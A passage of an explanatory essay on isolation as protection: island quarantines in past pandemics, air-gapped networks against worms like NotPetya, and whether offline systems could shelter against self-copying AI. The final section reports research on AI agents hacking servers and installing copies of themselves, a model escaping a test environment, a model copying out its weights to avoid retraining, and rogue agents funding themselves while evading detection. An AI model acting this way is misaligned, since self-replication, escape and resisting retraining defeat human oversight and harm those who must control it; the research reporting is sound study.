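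The quality of government may explain part of the pattern. Among the 19 islands for which Boyd and colleagues had corruption data, the estimated benefit of each extra day of closure halved when they adjusted for corruption, and it was no longer statistically significant. A government that can enforce a border closure is probably also better at testing, vaccination and running hospitals, and 19 islands are too few to separate these effects.

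The data from the Pacific also make the link between long closures and low mortality look more certain than it is. The six states in Oceania with the longest closures each have an excess mortality of exactly 0.0. Measurements in six countries would be unlikely to all give that result, so whoever compiled the estimates probably assumed it. The assumption may well be close to the truth, since the virus had barely reached some of these places.

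The comparison also stops at the end of 2021, before the virus spread in Samoa, so it can't show whether closure prevented deaths or only postponed them. New Zealand, which kept its border at the strictest level for 709 days, is a good test. According to *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024), the country had fewer deaths than expected in 2020–21, partly because other respiratory infections also fell. It had more than expected in 2022–23, with COVID-19 accounting for most of the excess, but its excess mortality for the whole period was still among the lowest in the world. The later deaths did not cancel out the earlier benefit because most people had some protection by the time the virus spread widely.

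Not every analysis supports border closures. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* matched countries that closed their borders with similar ones that did not, and tested islands separately. On islands, neither complete nor partial closures were followed by a significant fall in the growth of new cases. This is good evidence that closing a border does little once a virus is spreading inside. It is weaker evidence about a place like Samoa, which closed its border before it had any cases. Such a country has no growth in cases to slow, so the benefit of closing would not show up as a fall.

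Some places that are not islands also kept the virus out for long periods. Western Australia did so within a larger country, and Mongolia, which has land borders with Russia and China, had fewer deaths than expected in 2020–21. Water makes a border easier to control, but a government can sometimes control a land border too.

### Air travel and the price of closing

A long sea voyage in 1918 gave an infection time to become obvious or die out. An air passenger can catch influenza and reach an island before feeling ill. This mattered in the Pacific in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world. In *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, Kool, Pavlin and colleagues (2013) tracked the virus across 23 territories. French Polynesia confirmed the first case in June, after a tourist arrived from Boston. By the end of August, 19 territories had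 confirmed cases.

Many governments took the temperatures of arriving passengers, as the Samoan Epidemic Commission had wanted Apia's health officer to do in 1918. Kool and colleagues doubt that this delayed the virus much anywhere. The checks often missed fevers, some passengers had probably taken paracetamol, and others were still incubating the disease.

Three territories confirmed no cases. Niue, which had a weekly flight from Auckland, probably does not count as an escape. It had 61 cases of influenza-like illness in July. Five samples tested negative, but staff had collected them late in the outbreak, after most patients' fevers had gone. Pitcairn had only about 50 people and no airport, so it may have escaped through isolation alone, or may have had a few mild cases that nobody noticed.

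Tokelau has the best claim to being a refuge. Its three atolls had about 1,200 people and could be reached only by a ship that left Apia every two weeks. Travellers had to wait seven days in Apia first, and anyone with symptoms could not board. The voyage took two to four days, and passengers then spent another seven days in isolation, either on an uninhabited islet or in special buildings. Travellers could still catch influenza during the week in Apia, but the voyage and the second week kept them apart from the atoll's people for nine to eleven days, at least the nine days that Nishiura and colleagues recommended for small islands. Nine people in Tokelau had influenza-like symptoms, and all five samples tested were negative.

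By 2009, commercial flights reached every Pacific territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn, and Kool and colleagues thought this made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. A few governments closed their ports and airports for up to two weeks but could not keep them closed longer. WHO advised countries not to close their borders, which frustrated Pacific officials who knew what had happened in 1918.

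COVID-19 showed that Pacific governments could restrict flights for much longer when the danger was greater than in 2009. The 2009 influenza killed 21 people with confirmed infections in the whole region, and few governments would shut out tourists for two years to prevent that many deaths. Aircraft still make the timing harder, because a government has to act within days, when it may not yet know how deadly the disease is.

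*Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?* (Wilson, Boyd and colleagues, 2017) found that closing New Zealand's border completely could be worth the lost tourism and trade in some very severe pandemics. Boyd and colleagues later found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth during COVID-19. They concluded that strict closures may not do significant economic harm, but in their data, the countries in the richest third that had longer closures grew less than the rest of that third in both years studied. Samoa's hotels laid off 500 workers within weeks of the border closing.

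Closing the border can also let a country have fewer restrictions at home. *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes* (Summers, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) compared wealthy island countries and found that those that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus tended to do better than those that only tried to limit it. New Zealand had the lowest typical level of restrictions in the group, although Australia, which followed the same strategy, had the highest.

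### Which islands would make the best refuges?

Some researchers want to prepare islands for a much worse pandemic than COVID-19, so that at least one population survives with the skills to rebuild. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people. Wilson told a newspaper that a closed and self-sufficient island could shelter a "technologically-adept population that could repopulate the earth", according to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020). He accepted that smaller islands might survive too.

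*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* updated an earlier ranking of island refuges by combining 14 international indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia ranked first (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). Newswise's summary of the research lists Japan and Cuba next, and gives education, military capability, health security and vulnerability to climate change as examples of the factors. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, remote islands with few visitors tended to do better.

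A single score can be misleading because it usually lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A refuge that lets the disease in has failed, even if it scores well on everything else. Australia and New Zealand have the industry and food to keep going, but they also receive far more travellers than Tokelau and need a much larger quarantine system. COVID-19 leaked out of quarantine in both countries several times. They recovered by tracing contacts and imposing lockdowns, which might not be possible with a disease that spread faster or killed most of the people who caught it.

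Boyd and Wilson left for later research how quickly each country could close its border after another country detected a new disease, and whether large islands within a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, would make better refuges than whole nations. Tasmania kept influenza out longer than mainland Australia did in 1919. They also wanted to know how people would feel about other countries choosing their home as a refuge for humanity. Gunnison, in Colorado, needed its residents' cooperation just to keep visitors out for three months, and islanders might be less willing to cooperate if they had to turn away refugees from a deadly pandemic. According to a summary in Global & Disaster Medicine, the researchers suggested that New Zealand should rehearse closing its border quickly. A rehearsal could reveal confusion like that in Apia in 1918, when nobody at the port knew which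 quarantine regulations applied.

Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think islands offer some protection against disease but are vulnerable to tsunamis and to infections carried by birds. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, infrastructure failure, pandemics and other global catastrophes, and found no country well placed for all of them. Australia came closest, partly because they counted how often the literature named or implied each country, which favours places that researchers have already studied. Boyd co-wrote the review, and its figures for islands in the COVID-19 pandemic come from his own study, so it does not independently confirm his ranking.

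### Could a disease kill everyone?

Isolated communities are also the basis of an argument that disease is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Humanity lives in so many scattered places, the argument goes, that some people would always survive. It depends on three premises:

1. Some groups never catch the disease, or keep it out until the danger is over.
2. At least one of these groups has enough people to recover.
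3. That group can live without trade.

The same group has to meet all three conditions. It does not help if one island escapes the disease but has too few people, while another has enough people but catches it.

The first premise has some support from 1918, when the virus missed some communities. Tokelau probably escaped the 2009 pandemic, and several Pacific states kept COVID-19 out for two years. Today's potential refuges have better tests and much faster warning than Poyer had.

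But a refuge has to outlast the danger. Vaccines from factories abroad made it much safer for Samoa to reopen in 2022. If a pandemic killed nearly everyone outside, a refuge would have to make its own vaccine or wait for the disease to die out.

A disease that spreads only between people would probably die out, because it would eventually run out of people to infect. Island populations offer some evidence for this. *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations* compared how often four childhood infections disappeared from different countries. After adjusting for population and other factors, it estimated that measles was about 1.5 times as likely to die out in an island country as elsewhere. Rubella and whooping cough were about twice as likely to die out, and mumps was ten times as likely, though the mumps estimate is very uncertain. Infections often disappear from a population until a traveller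 brings them back, which happens less on islands. After a catastrophic pandemic, there would be few travellers left to reintroduce the disease.

Waiting would be much less reliable against a disease that also lived in animals. Birds could carry it past any border controls, and survivors might catch it from wildlife years later. A disease that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could reach the refuges before anyone knew to close them. Samoa extended its COVID-19 quarantine from 14 to 21 days, but no fixed period is safe against a disease whose incubation period is unknown.

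A deliberate attack could also make all the refuges fail together. Natural diseases spread along trade and travel routes, so remote places tend to have more time to prepare. Someone who wanted to kill everyone could release an engineered disease in many places at once, including the refuges. The chance that at least one refuge escapes would then be much lower than the formula for independent refuges implies. Natural pandemics are therefore only weak evidence about an engineered one.

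Extinction would also require nearly everyone who caught the disease to die. If a disease infected every person on Earth and killed 99.9 percent of them, about 8 million people would survive. The 1918 influenza killed only a small share of those infected in most places, and even Okak, in Labrador, had dozens of survivors. That is reassuring about diseases like influenza, but we can't learn from 1918 how well a quarantine would hold against a disease that killed almost every patient. People might obey the rules more carefully out of fear, but many more people would also try to reach the refuge by boat.

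### Enough people to recover

By an old rule of thumb in conservation biology, a population needs at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. Biologists still argue about the numbers. A human population also has fewer breeding individuals than people, because some are too old or too young to have children and others never do, so a refuge of a few thousand people would be safer than one of 500. A larger group could also better survive bad luck, such as a storm that sank most of its fishing boats.

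Pitcairn's 50 people would probably be too few to repopulate the world, and Tokelau's 1,200 might not be enough. American Samoa, with about 8,000 people in 1918, should have had enough. The naval station at Yerba Buena had about 6,000, but nearly all of them were men, so it would have been useless for this purpose.

Aboriginal Tasmanians, who probably numbered several thousand, were cut off from the mainland for roughly 10,000 years after the sea rose. A population of that size can therefore survive long isolation, though the Tasmanians already knew how to live there without outside supplies. Many islands today have far more people, so the second premise is probably the easiest to meet.

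Survivors who stayed isolated for generations might also be vulnerable to ordinary infections when they met other people again, as the islanders of Niue and Jaluit may have been. A refuge with several thousand people might recover after losing a tenth of them in a later epidemic, but one with a few hundred would be less able to.

### Living without trade

No refuge in 1918 had to do without outside supplies for years. American Samoa and Yerba Buena kept receiving goods by boat, and the islands that closed in 2020 kept importing fuel, medicine and other goods. All these places kept people out while the rest of the world went on producing what they needed, so they do not test the third premise.

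How hard this would be depends on what the survivors want to preserve. Jehn and colleagues expect fuel and medicine to become a problem quickly on islands that cannot make their own. New Zealand produces nitrogen fertiliser, and the phosphorus already in its soil might last for years or even decades, but the country has a small industrial base. They consider continued trade essential even for Australia. A country that lost all its trading partners would probably lose much of its technology as machines wore out and it could not get replacement parts.

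Preventing extinction requires much less than preserving an industrial country. People lived in Samoa for more than two thousand years before European ships arrived, feeding themselves from gardens and the sea. But American Samoa now has about six times as many people as it had in 1918, and many of them rely on imported food and fuel. If trade stopped, some might starve, even though a smaller population could live there indefinitely.

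Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands are among the more promising places for bare survival. Jehn and colleagues note that both produce far more food than they need, and that people there could keep up traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe, although neither country has the industry to maintain a modern economy alone. Each has several hundred thousand people spread over many islands, so an infection that reached the capital would not necessarily reach every village. Both probably escaped the 1918 influenza, when Vanuatu was called the New Hebrides.

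These two countries alone make it hard to see how a natural disease that spread only between people could cause extinction. It would have to reach all their inhabited islands before contact stopped, and then kill almost everyone on each. An engineered disease released there on purpose, or one that birds could carry between islands, might not face the same obstacle.

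## How well has disconnection protected computers from self-copying programs?

For a computer, the closest equivalent of a geographic refuge is having no network connection. Engineers and owners separate machines from a network in several ways:

- An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer or local network and the outside. Computers on an air-gapped network can still be connected to each other.
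- A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. A power station can use one to send readings to its head office without accepting anything back.
- An offline backup is a copy of data or software that its owner keeps disconnected. It does not keep the live system running, but the owner can use it to rebuild the system after an attack.
- A machine that happens to be switched off cannot receive or run anything, but this protection ends when someone turns it on.

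Whether a one-way link protects a computer from infection depends on the link's direction. A link that only lets data in can stop secrets from leaking out, but it will also let in an infected file.

*CI Fortify* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security advice for operators of essential services, distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a network and keep running it. An operator who disconnects from head office may find that nobody can log in, because the server that checks passwords is at head office. Many organisations use software settings to divide shared equipment into several networks, but the directorate considers this minimally effective. An intruder who takes control of the equipment can change the settings.

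### How a worm spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Once running, it looks for other computers it can reach over the network. It gets into one of them, often by using a stolen password or a software flaw, then installs and starts a copy of itself, which does the same.

A worm can reach a machine that has no connection only in something that people bring to it, such as a USB drive, a maintenance engineer's laptop, a software update or a new component. But people who run isolated machines need these things, so the isolation has to have occasional exceptions, as the quarantine at Suva did for the *Talune*'s labourers.

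The formula for infected ships also applies to deliveries into an isolated network. If somebody carries in one USB drive a week, and each drive has a 1 percent chance of bringing in a worm that takes hold, the network has an 88 percent chance of staying clean for three months but only about a 0.5 percent chance for ten years. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real deliveries are not independent, since one infected update can reach many isolated sites at once.

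A quarantine period is less useful against worms than against influenza, because a worm on a USB drive can still spread after a year in a drawer. Holding a file back for a few weeks helps only if somebody learns to recognise the worm in the meantime.

### NotPetya and the server that lost power

In June 2017, hackers took over the update server for MeDoc, a Ukrainian program for filing taxes, and used it to send out a worm later known as NotPetya. The worm encrypted computers' files and displayed a $300 ransom demand, but paying did not restore them. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who wrote a book about the hackers, told the podcaster Jack Rhysider that the United States and four allied governments blamed the Russian military.

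The Danish shipping company Maersk ran MeDoc on a computer in its Odessa office. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports a 2019 talk by Adam Banks, who ran the company's technology during the attack. Maersk had installed the update that fixed the Windows flaw NotPetya used, but the worm could also spread by using stolen login details. The day before the attack, an administrator with access to the whole network had logged on to the MeDoc machine. According to Banks, NotPetya infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

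Banks ordered the whole network shut down, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO*, this took six to eight hours, and the worm had finished long before then. He also sent staff into the Copenhagen office to unplug any computers that were switched off, presumably so that nobody could start them while they were still connected. Only eight of the 3,492 computers there were working.

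Maersk's most serious loss was its directory, the record of every user's account, password and permissions. More than a hundred servers, called domain controllers, held copies of it and backed each other up. Maersk had planned for one or several of them to fail, but they were all connected, and the worm wiped every one it could reach.

One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. Greenberg says the server was in Ghana and its connection was too slow to send the data to England, where Maersk was rebuilding its network. He says the Ghanaian staff had no visas to take the data there, so they flew to Nigeria and handed it to colleagues from London.

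Maersk's executives place the server in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks described a 48-hour power cut there, after which the local administrator removed the hard drive and the company jet collected them both. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, also named Lagos, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Since the drive passed through Nigeria in Greenberg's version too, one side may have confused the place where it was handed over with the server's location. Banks was in charge at the time, which supports Lagos, but Greenberg had spent months interviewing people about the attack. In both accounts, an accidental loss of power saved the data.

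Powell and Banks disagree more about how much the server mattered. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell says Maersk could recover only because of the server's copy. Banks estimated that it saved up to four weeks. Banks's account is more convincing, because he ran the recovery and explained what else had survived. The worm had not infected Maersk's mainframes, its Linux servers or its main data storage, so the company still had some usable backups, although the index to them was on an infected machine.

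Even with the directory, recovery was slow. Restoring the directory itself took nine days. Maersk's chairman said staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, but Banks said the business was not fully back online for three months.

Some organisations in Ukraine disconnected on purpose during the NotPetya attack. Administrators at the Health Ministry took its network offline early in the day, which Greenberg thinks probably spared it terrible damage. Many others also disconnected, but usually after NotPetya had infected most of their machines.

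Barriers inside Maersk's network might have helped almost as much as disconnection. Banks guessed that the worm would have affected 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if no employee had held permanent administrator rights.

### Offline backups and ransomware

Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. A victim with a clean backup can often restore the data without paying, so criminals try to destroy the backups. Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan* cites research by the security company Sophos in which 94 percent of victims said attackers had tried to compromise their backups. The attackers succeeded in 57 percent of those attempts, which is about 54 percent of all the victims.

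Victims who lost their backups had a median recovery bill of nearly $3 million, compared with about $375,000 for the others. They were also about twice as likely to pay the ransom. Other weaknesses may explain some of this gap, because an organisation that leaves its backups exposed is probably less secure in other ways. Elastio is a security company with an interest in the subject, but the figures are still a good reason to keep a copy where an intruder on the network cannot reach it.

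Sophos surveys victims every year. For Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), it questioned 2,158 people responsible for technology and security in 17 countries. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* gives the results for three years:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored data from backups | 68% | 54% | 66% |
| Paid a ransom to recover data | 56% | 49% | 48% |

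The 2026 percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 14 percent of the victims did both. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026) reports that 60 percent of victims in the United States used backups, up from 43 percent the year before. Backups are clearly useful, but these figures combine online and offline copies, so they cannot show how much disconnection adds.

Having a backup does not guarantee a full recovery. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* reports a 2026 survey by Veeam, which sells backup software. Nine in ten security leaders believed they could recover quickly, but only 28 percent of organisations had fully restored their data after an attack. On average, organisations recovered 72 percent of their data.

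An offline backup also starts to go out of date as soon as its owner disconnects it, and the owner has to reconnect it to make the next copy. Banks recommended keeping several backups and disconnecting them in weekly rotation. The company might then lose up to a week's work, but an attacker could not reach all the copies at once. But if the worm was already in the live system, undetected, when staff made the copy, restoring the backup may bring the worm back. Keeping several copies of different ages makes it more likely that one is clean.

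### When programs crossed the gap

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on it, called Agent.btz, spread through unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, made the breach public in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The military banned USB drives for a time, and the clean-up took more than a year. The classified networks had no open connection to the internet, but this did not stop the program from spreading once it was inside, because the networks linked many computers to each other.

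Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, was designed to cause physical damage only where it found particular equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists it as the first malicious program to target operational technology, the computers that control machinery, and records that it damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The control systems at the Natanz enrichment plant were not connected to the internet, and investigators generally believe that a USB drive or a contractor's computer carried the program in. Stuxnet also spread to ordinary computers in many other countries.

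A more recent case involves GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and on a government organisation in Europe between May 2022 and March 2024. USB drives carried programs to the embassy's isolated computers. SecurityWeek reports that in both cases the group used software made for air-gapped systems to collect and remove sensitive information, but its report is based on ESET's research and is not independent confirmation.

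Stealing data from an air-gapped computer is harder than destroying it, because the stolen files have to get back out across the gap, while a destructive program only has to cross it once. ESET found it quite unusual that one group had deployed two separate sets of tools for air-gapped systems within five years. This suggests that few attackers have the skill or the motive to deploy even one set.

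Agent.btz, Stuxnet and GoldenJackal's tools all reached isolated machines through people who had legitimate reasons to carry things to them. NotPetya spread very fast over networks but could not reach a server without power. Disconnection therefore seems to protect well against a program that only spreads over networks, but less reliably against a skilled attacker who plans for it.

It is hard to measure how often disconnection has kept self-copying programs out, or how often it has failed. Nobody counts the worms that failed to reach an isolated computer, and spies who infect one try to keep it secret. Isolated computers may also have undiscovered infections because fewer people monitor them.

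### What governments now ask of essential services

In October 2025, through its CI Fortify programme, the Australian Signals Directorate asked operators of essential services to prepare to isolate their vital control systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering their services. It also asked them to be able to rebuild those systems completely from tested offline backups and spare equipment.

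The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced its own CI Fortify on 5 May 2026. The agency advises critical infrastructure operators to plan to work in isolation for "weeks to months" (CyberScoop, *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*). CISA assumes that telephone and internet services, suppliers and contractors may all be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the control systems (TechInformed, *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*). It has begun trial assessments with some companies, but the guidance is not binding (Crowell & Moring, *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

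In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published more detailed advice with agencies in Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*). The advice mainly concerns hackers working for foreign states, who may enter a network years before a conflict and wait. The Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* also mentions advanced AI among the technologies that make attackers more capable.

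The agencies recommend disconnecting in stages as the danger grows. Their example is an imaginary electricity transmission company, which would:

1. Stop employees from reaching the control systems from home.
2. Stop remote access from computers on the company's own premises.
3. Disconnect the control systems from the office network.
4. Cut the less important links to other control systems, including those of other power companies.
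5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what would trigger each stage. A staged plan could work well if the threat builds up over days or weeks, as influenza did for Gunnison, Colorado. It would be too slow for a worm like NotPetya if it arrived without warning, since Maersk had only minutes to respond. Disconnection also can't remove a program that is already inside. It cuts the program off from the people controlling it, but the program might have instructions to act by itself. The Australian agency therefore treats rebuilding as a separate ability that operators need even if they can isolate their systems.

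Operators must also agree with their most important customers on how much service to provide during isolation. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that water systems are not necessarily designed to put particular customers first, but energy and transport companies can more easily choose which load or cargo to prioritise.

Complete isolation is impractical for some services. A company with sites spread over a large area may have to send control signals over a telephone company's lines. The agencies advise these companies to encrypt the traffic with dedicated equipment, treat the telephone company's network as hostile and prepare to rebuild quickly.

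They want operators to test the isolation of all vital systems periodically, because testing only one may miss its dependence on another. They also want operators to keep a printed copy of the plan. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice to companies, according to Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*. In Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response*, one of the centre's directors cites coordinated attacks on Polish energy systems as a reason for essential services to prepare.

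Three months is a planning target, and power or water companies may not be able to meet it. The Australian agency expects that operators may struggle at first to isolate their systems completely.

### The costs of disconnection

A company that disconnects may have to stop its service if it can't run its equipment independently. In 2021 attackers got into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

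Isolated computers miss software updates, including fixes for newly discovered flaws. Fewer attackers can reach those flaws while the computers are isolated, but a worm that arrives on a USB drive can infect them more easily. The danger also increases when the operator reconnects them. Remote islands such as Niue may have faced a similar problem when contact with outsiders increased. Engineers, however, can install the missing updates before reconnecting if they have a safe way to bring them in.

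Bringing data into an offline system is also risky. The July 2026 advice warns that people will rely more on removable media to move data across the gap, while the machines that check those drives for malicious software may themselves miss updates. The checks would then become less reliable as staff had more drives to check.

Once a network is isolated, the specialists who normally monitor it from outside can no longer see into it, so the operator's own employees have to look for intruders. They also have to check that the network stays isolated, since someone could reconnect it to other networks by mistake. The agencies recommend regularly testing whether messages can still pass between them, with an alarm if any do.

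A one-way link, or data diode, can reduce this loss by sending readings out, but operators need expert help to install one. Many programs exchange messages in both directions before they send any data, so the equipment on either side may stop working properly if the diode blocks the replies.

Isolation also makes more work for staff. They have to transfer by hand the data that control systems used to exchange automatically with other networks, and they may have to repair equipment without help from a supplier's engineers. The agencies expect operators to compete for the same suppliers, repair specialists, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. They recommend checking in advance that contracts guarantee priority support, but a supplier cannot give every customer priority.

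Maersk's recovery shows how much outside help a company may need. Banks had about 2,000 technology staff and brought in another 10,000 people from the consulting firm Deloitte and IBM. Those companies and Microsoft also used their networks to send clean software to their local offices, where people copied it onto USB drives for Maersk. Employees whose office phones had failed coordinated through WhatsApp on their personal mobiles. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance, and 95 percent of its containers arrived on time. Maersk could not have recovered in the same way if the worm had also disabled the consultants, the mobile networks and the ports.

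## Could offline systems be refuges from self-copying AI?

The NotPetya worm could run on an ordinary office computer, but a self-copying AI would need a much more powerful machine. A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output. An AI agent combines such a model with software that lets it carry out tasks on a computer. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a complete replica of an agent must include the weights, the application code and the software environment that runs them.

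### What a copy needs from its host

To copy itself, an AI agent first needs access to its own weights. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a model normally can't read its weights, but an agent that could open the file containing them could copy the file and start a second instance. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, so an agent built on one of these models would have to steal them. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes copying much easier for an agent that runs on one of these "open-weight" models.

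The new host then needs enough storage and suitable chips. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several open-weight models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The largest model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive. But the model also has to fit into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The largest model needed two high-end GPUs, and the smaller ones ran on one. Only a small share of the servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, though this share is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

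A copy also needs electricity to run. It needs a connection to arrive over the network and to affect other computers, but not to keep running. Air and colleagues found that a copy had no outside dependencies once the transfer was complete. Disconnecting a server that already contains a copy would therefore trap it there without stopping it.

Most computers are too small to run a copy of the AI, but an AI running elsewhere could still attack them. For example, the computer that controls a town's water pumps has no room for a model's weights and no GPU to run them, but an agent on a distant server could break into it over a network, as a human hacker would.

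These two dangers call for isolating different machines. Few office computers could run the AI, so disconnecting a million of them would hardly slow its spread. Disconnecting data centres full of GPUs might slow it a lot, but would not protect a waterworks that an existing copy was already attacking.

### How well can AI copy itself?

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives results from RepliBench. This set of 20 evaluations tests skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing financial companies' identity checks. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent.

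The Institute still thought that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. Models also did worst at the later stages, installing themselves on new computers and keeping access to them. But a program that can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. The Institute's results also cover only models released up to October 2025.

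Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026. They told agents to break into a server and install a working model on it. Some agents refused, so the success rates below count only the runs in which the agent tried.

| Model in control | Runs | Tried | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
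| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The two Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead.

The servers were easy targets because each had one simple security flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agents which server to attack. Even the older models could often break in but failed to set up a copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, over nine months, was therefore in copying, where the Institute had found models weakest.

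In another trial, the researchers gave a single instruction to an agent running the smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada. Its copies spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. This shows that a copy can make more copies, but not how often it will succeed. In separate trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the next and 6 percent for the one after that.

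For the number of copies to grow, each copy would have to produce more than one new copy, on average, before someone shut it down. An influenza epidemic likewise needs each patient to infect more than one other person. A copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself at a success rate of 6 percent, or three at 33 percent. Outside the laboratory, it would also have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into.

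In 2026 a leading AI model also got out of a test environment that was supposed to isolate it, though it did not copy itself.

An AI that can copy itself may not try to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt it spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried under particular conditions. In one, by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. A person could deliberately start the copying, as the people behind NotPetya did, and then the AI's own tendencies would matter much less.

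METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has analysed what rogue agents might do outside human control. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of that analysis, reports that the agents could earn significant money from illicit activities such as scams and acquire many GPUs. Authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of these agents. METR nevertheless gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on broader abilities such as adapting to new situations.

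A single copy would not need much money. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. If copies could pay for their own hosts, isolating everyone else's computers would protect those computers but would not stop the copies from spreading.

According to Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected in a 2026 study that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months.

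### Would Pago Pago's quarantine work against an AI?

Governor Poyer knew that influenza was spreading before it reached American Samoa. People might get less warning of a self-copying AI. In Air and colleagues' tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. An AI might reach every suitable server it could break into before anyone noticed the first copy. Large file transfers and unusual GPU activity could reveal it, but data centres handle both every day. Developers' rules may also give less warning than they once did, because Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication as a threshold that by itself triggers stronger safeguards or delays a release.

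Officials might also not know who or what was attacking them. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants found they had to identify the attacker before they could shape an international response. A power company might not need to do so before disconnecting, since an air gap works the same way against an AI and a hostile state. The attacker's identity would matter more for deciding when to reconnect. A government can negotiate an end to another state's attack, but it might have nobody to negotiate with if an AI was acting alone.

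An offline network can have fewer entrances than Tutuila, which had one legal port but many beaches where boats could land. Engineers can remove wireless equipment, block unused sockets, and send the remaining deliveries through one checkpoint. Anyone inspecting a routine update would probably notice an extra 119 gigabytes, and the network would need GPUs to run the model. A program that only did damage might be tiny, so an air gap should be better at keeping out a working copy of the model than at preventing sabotage.

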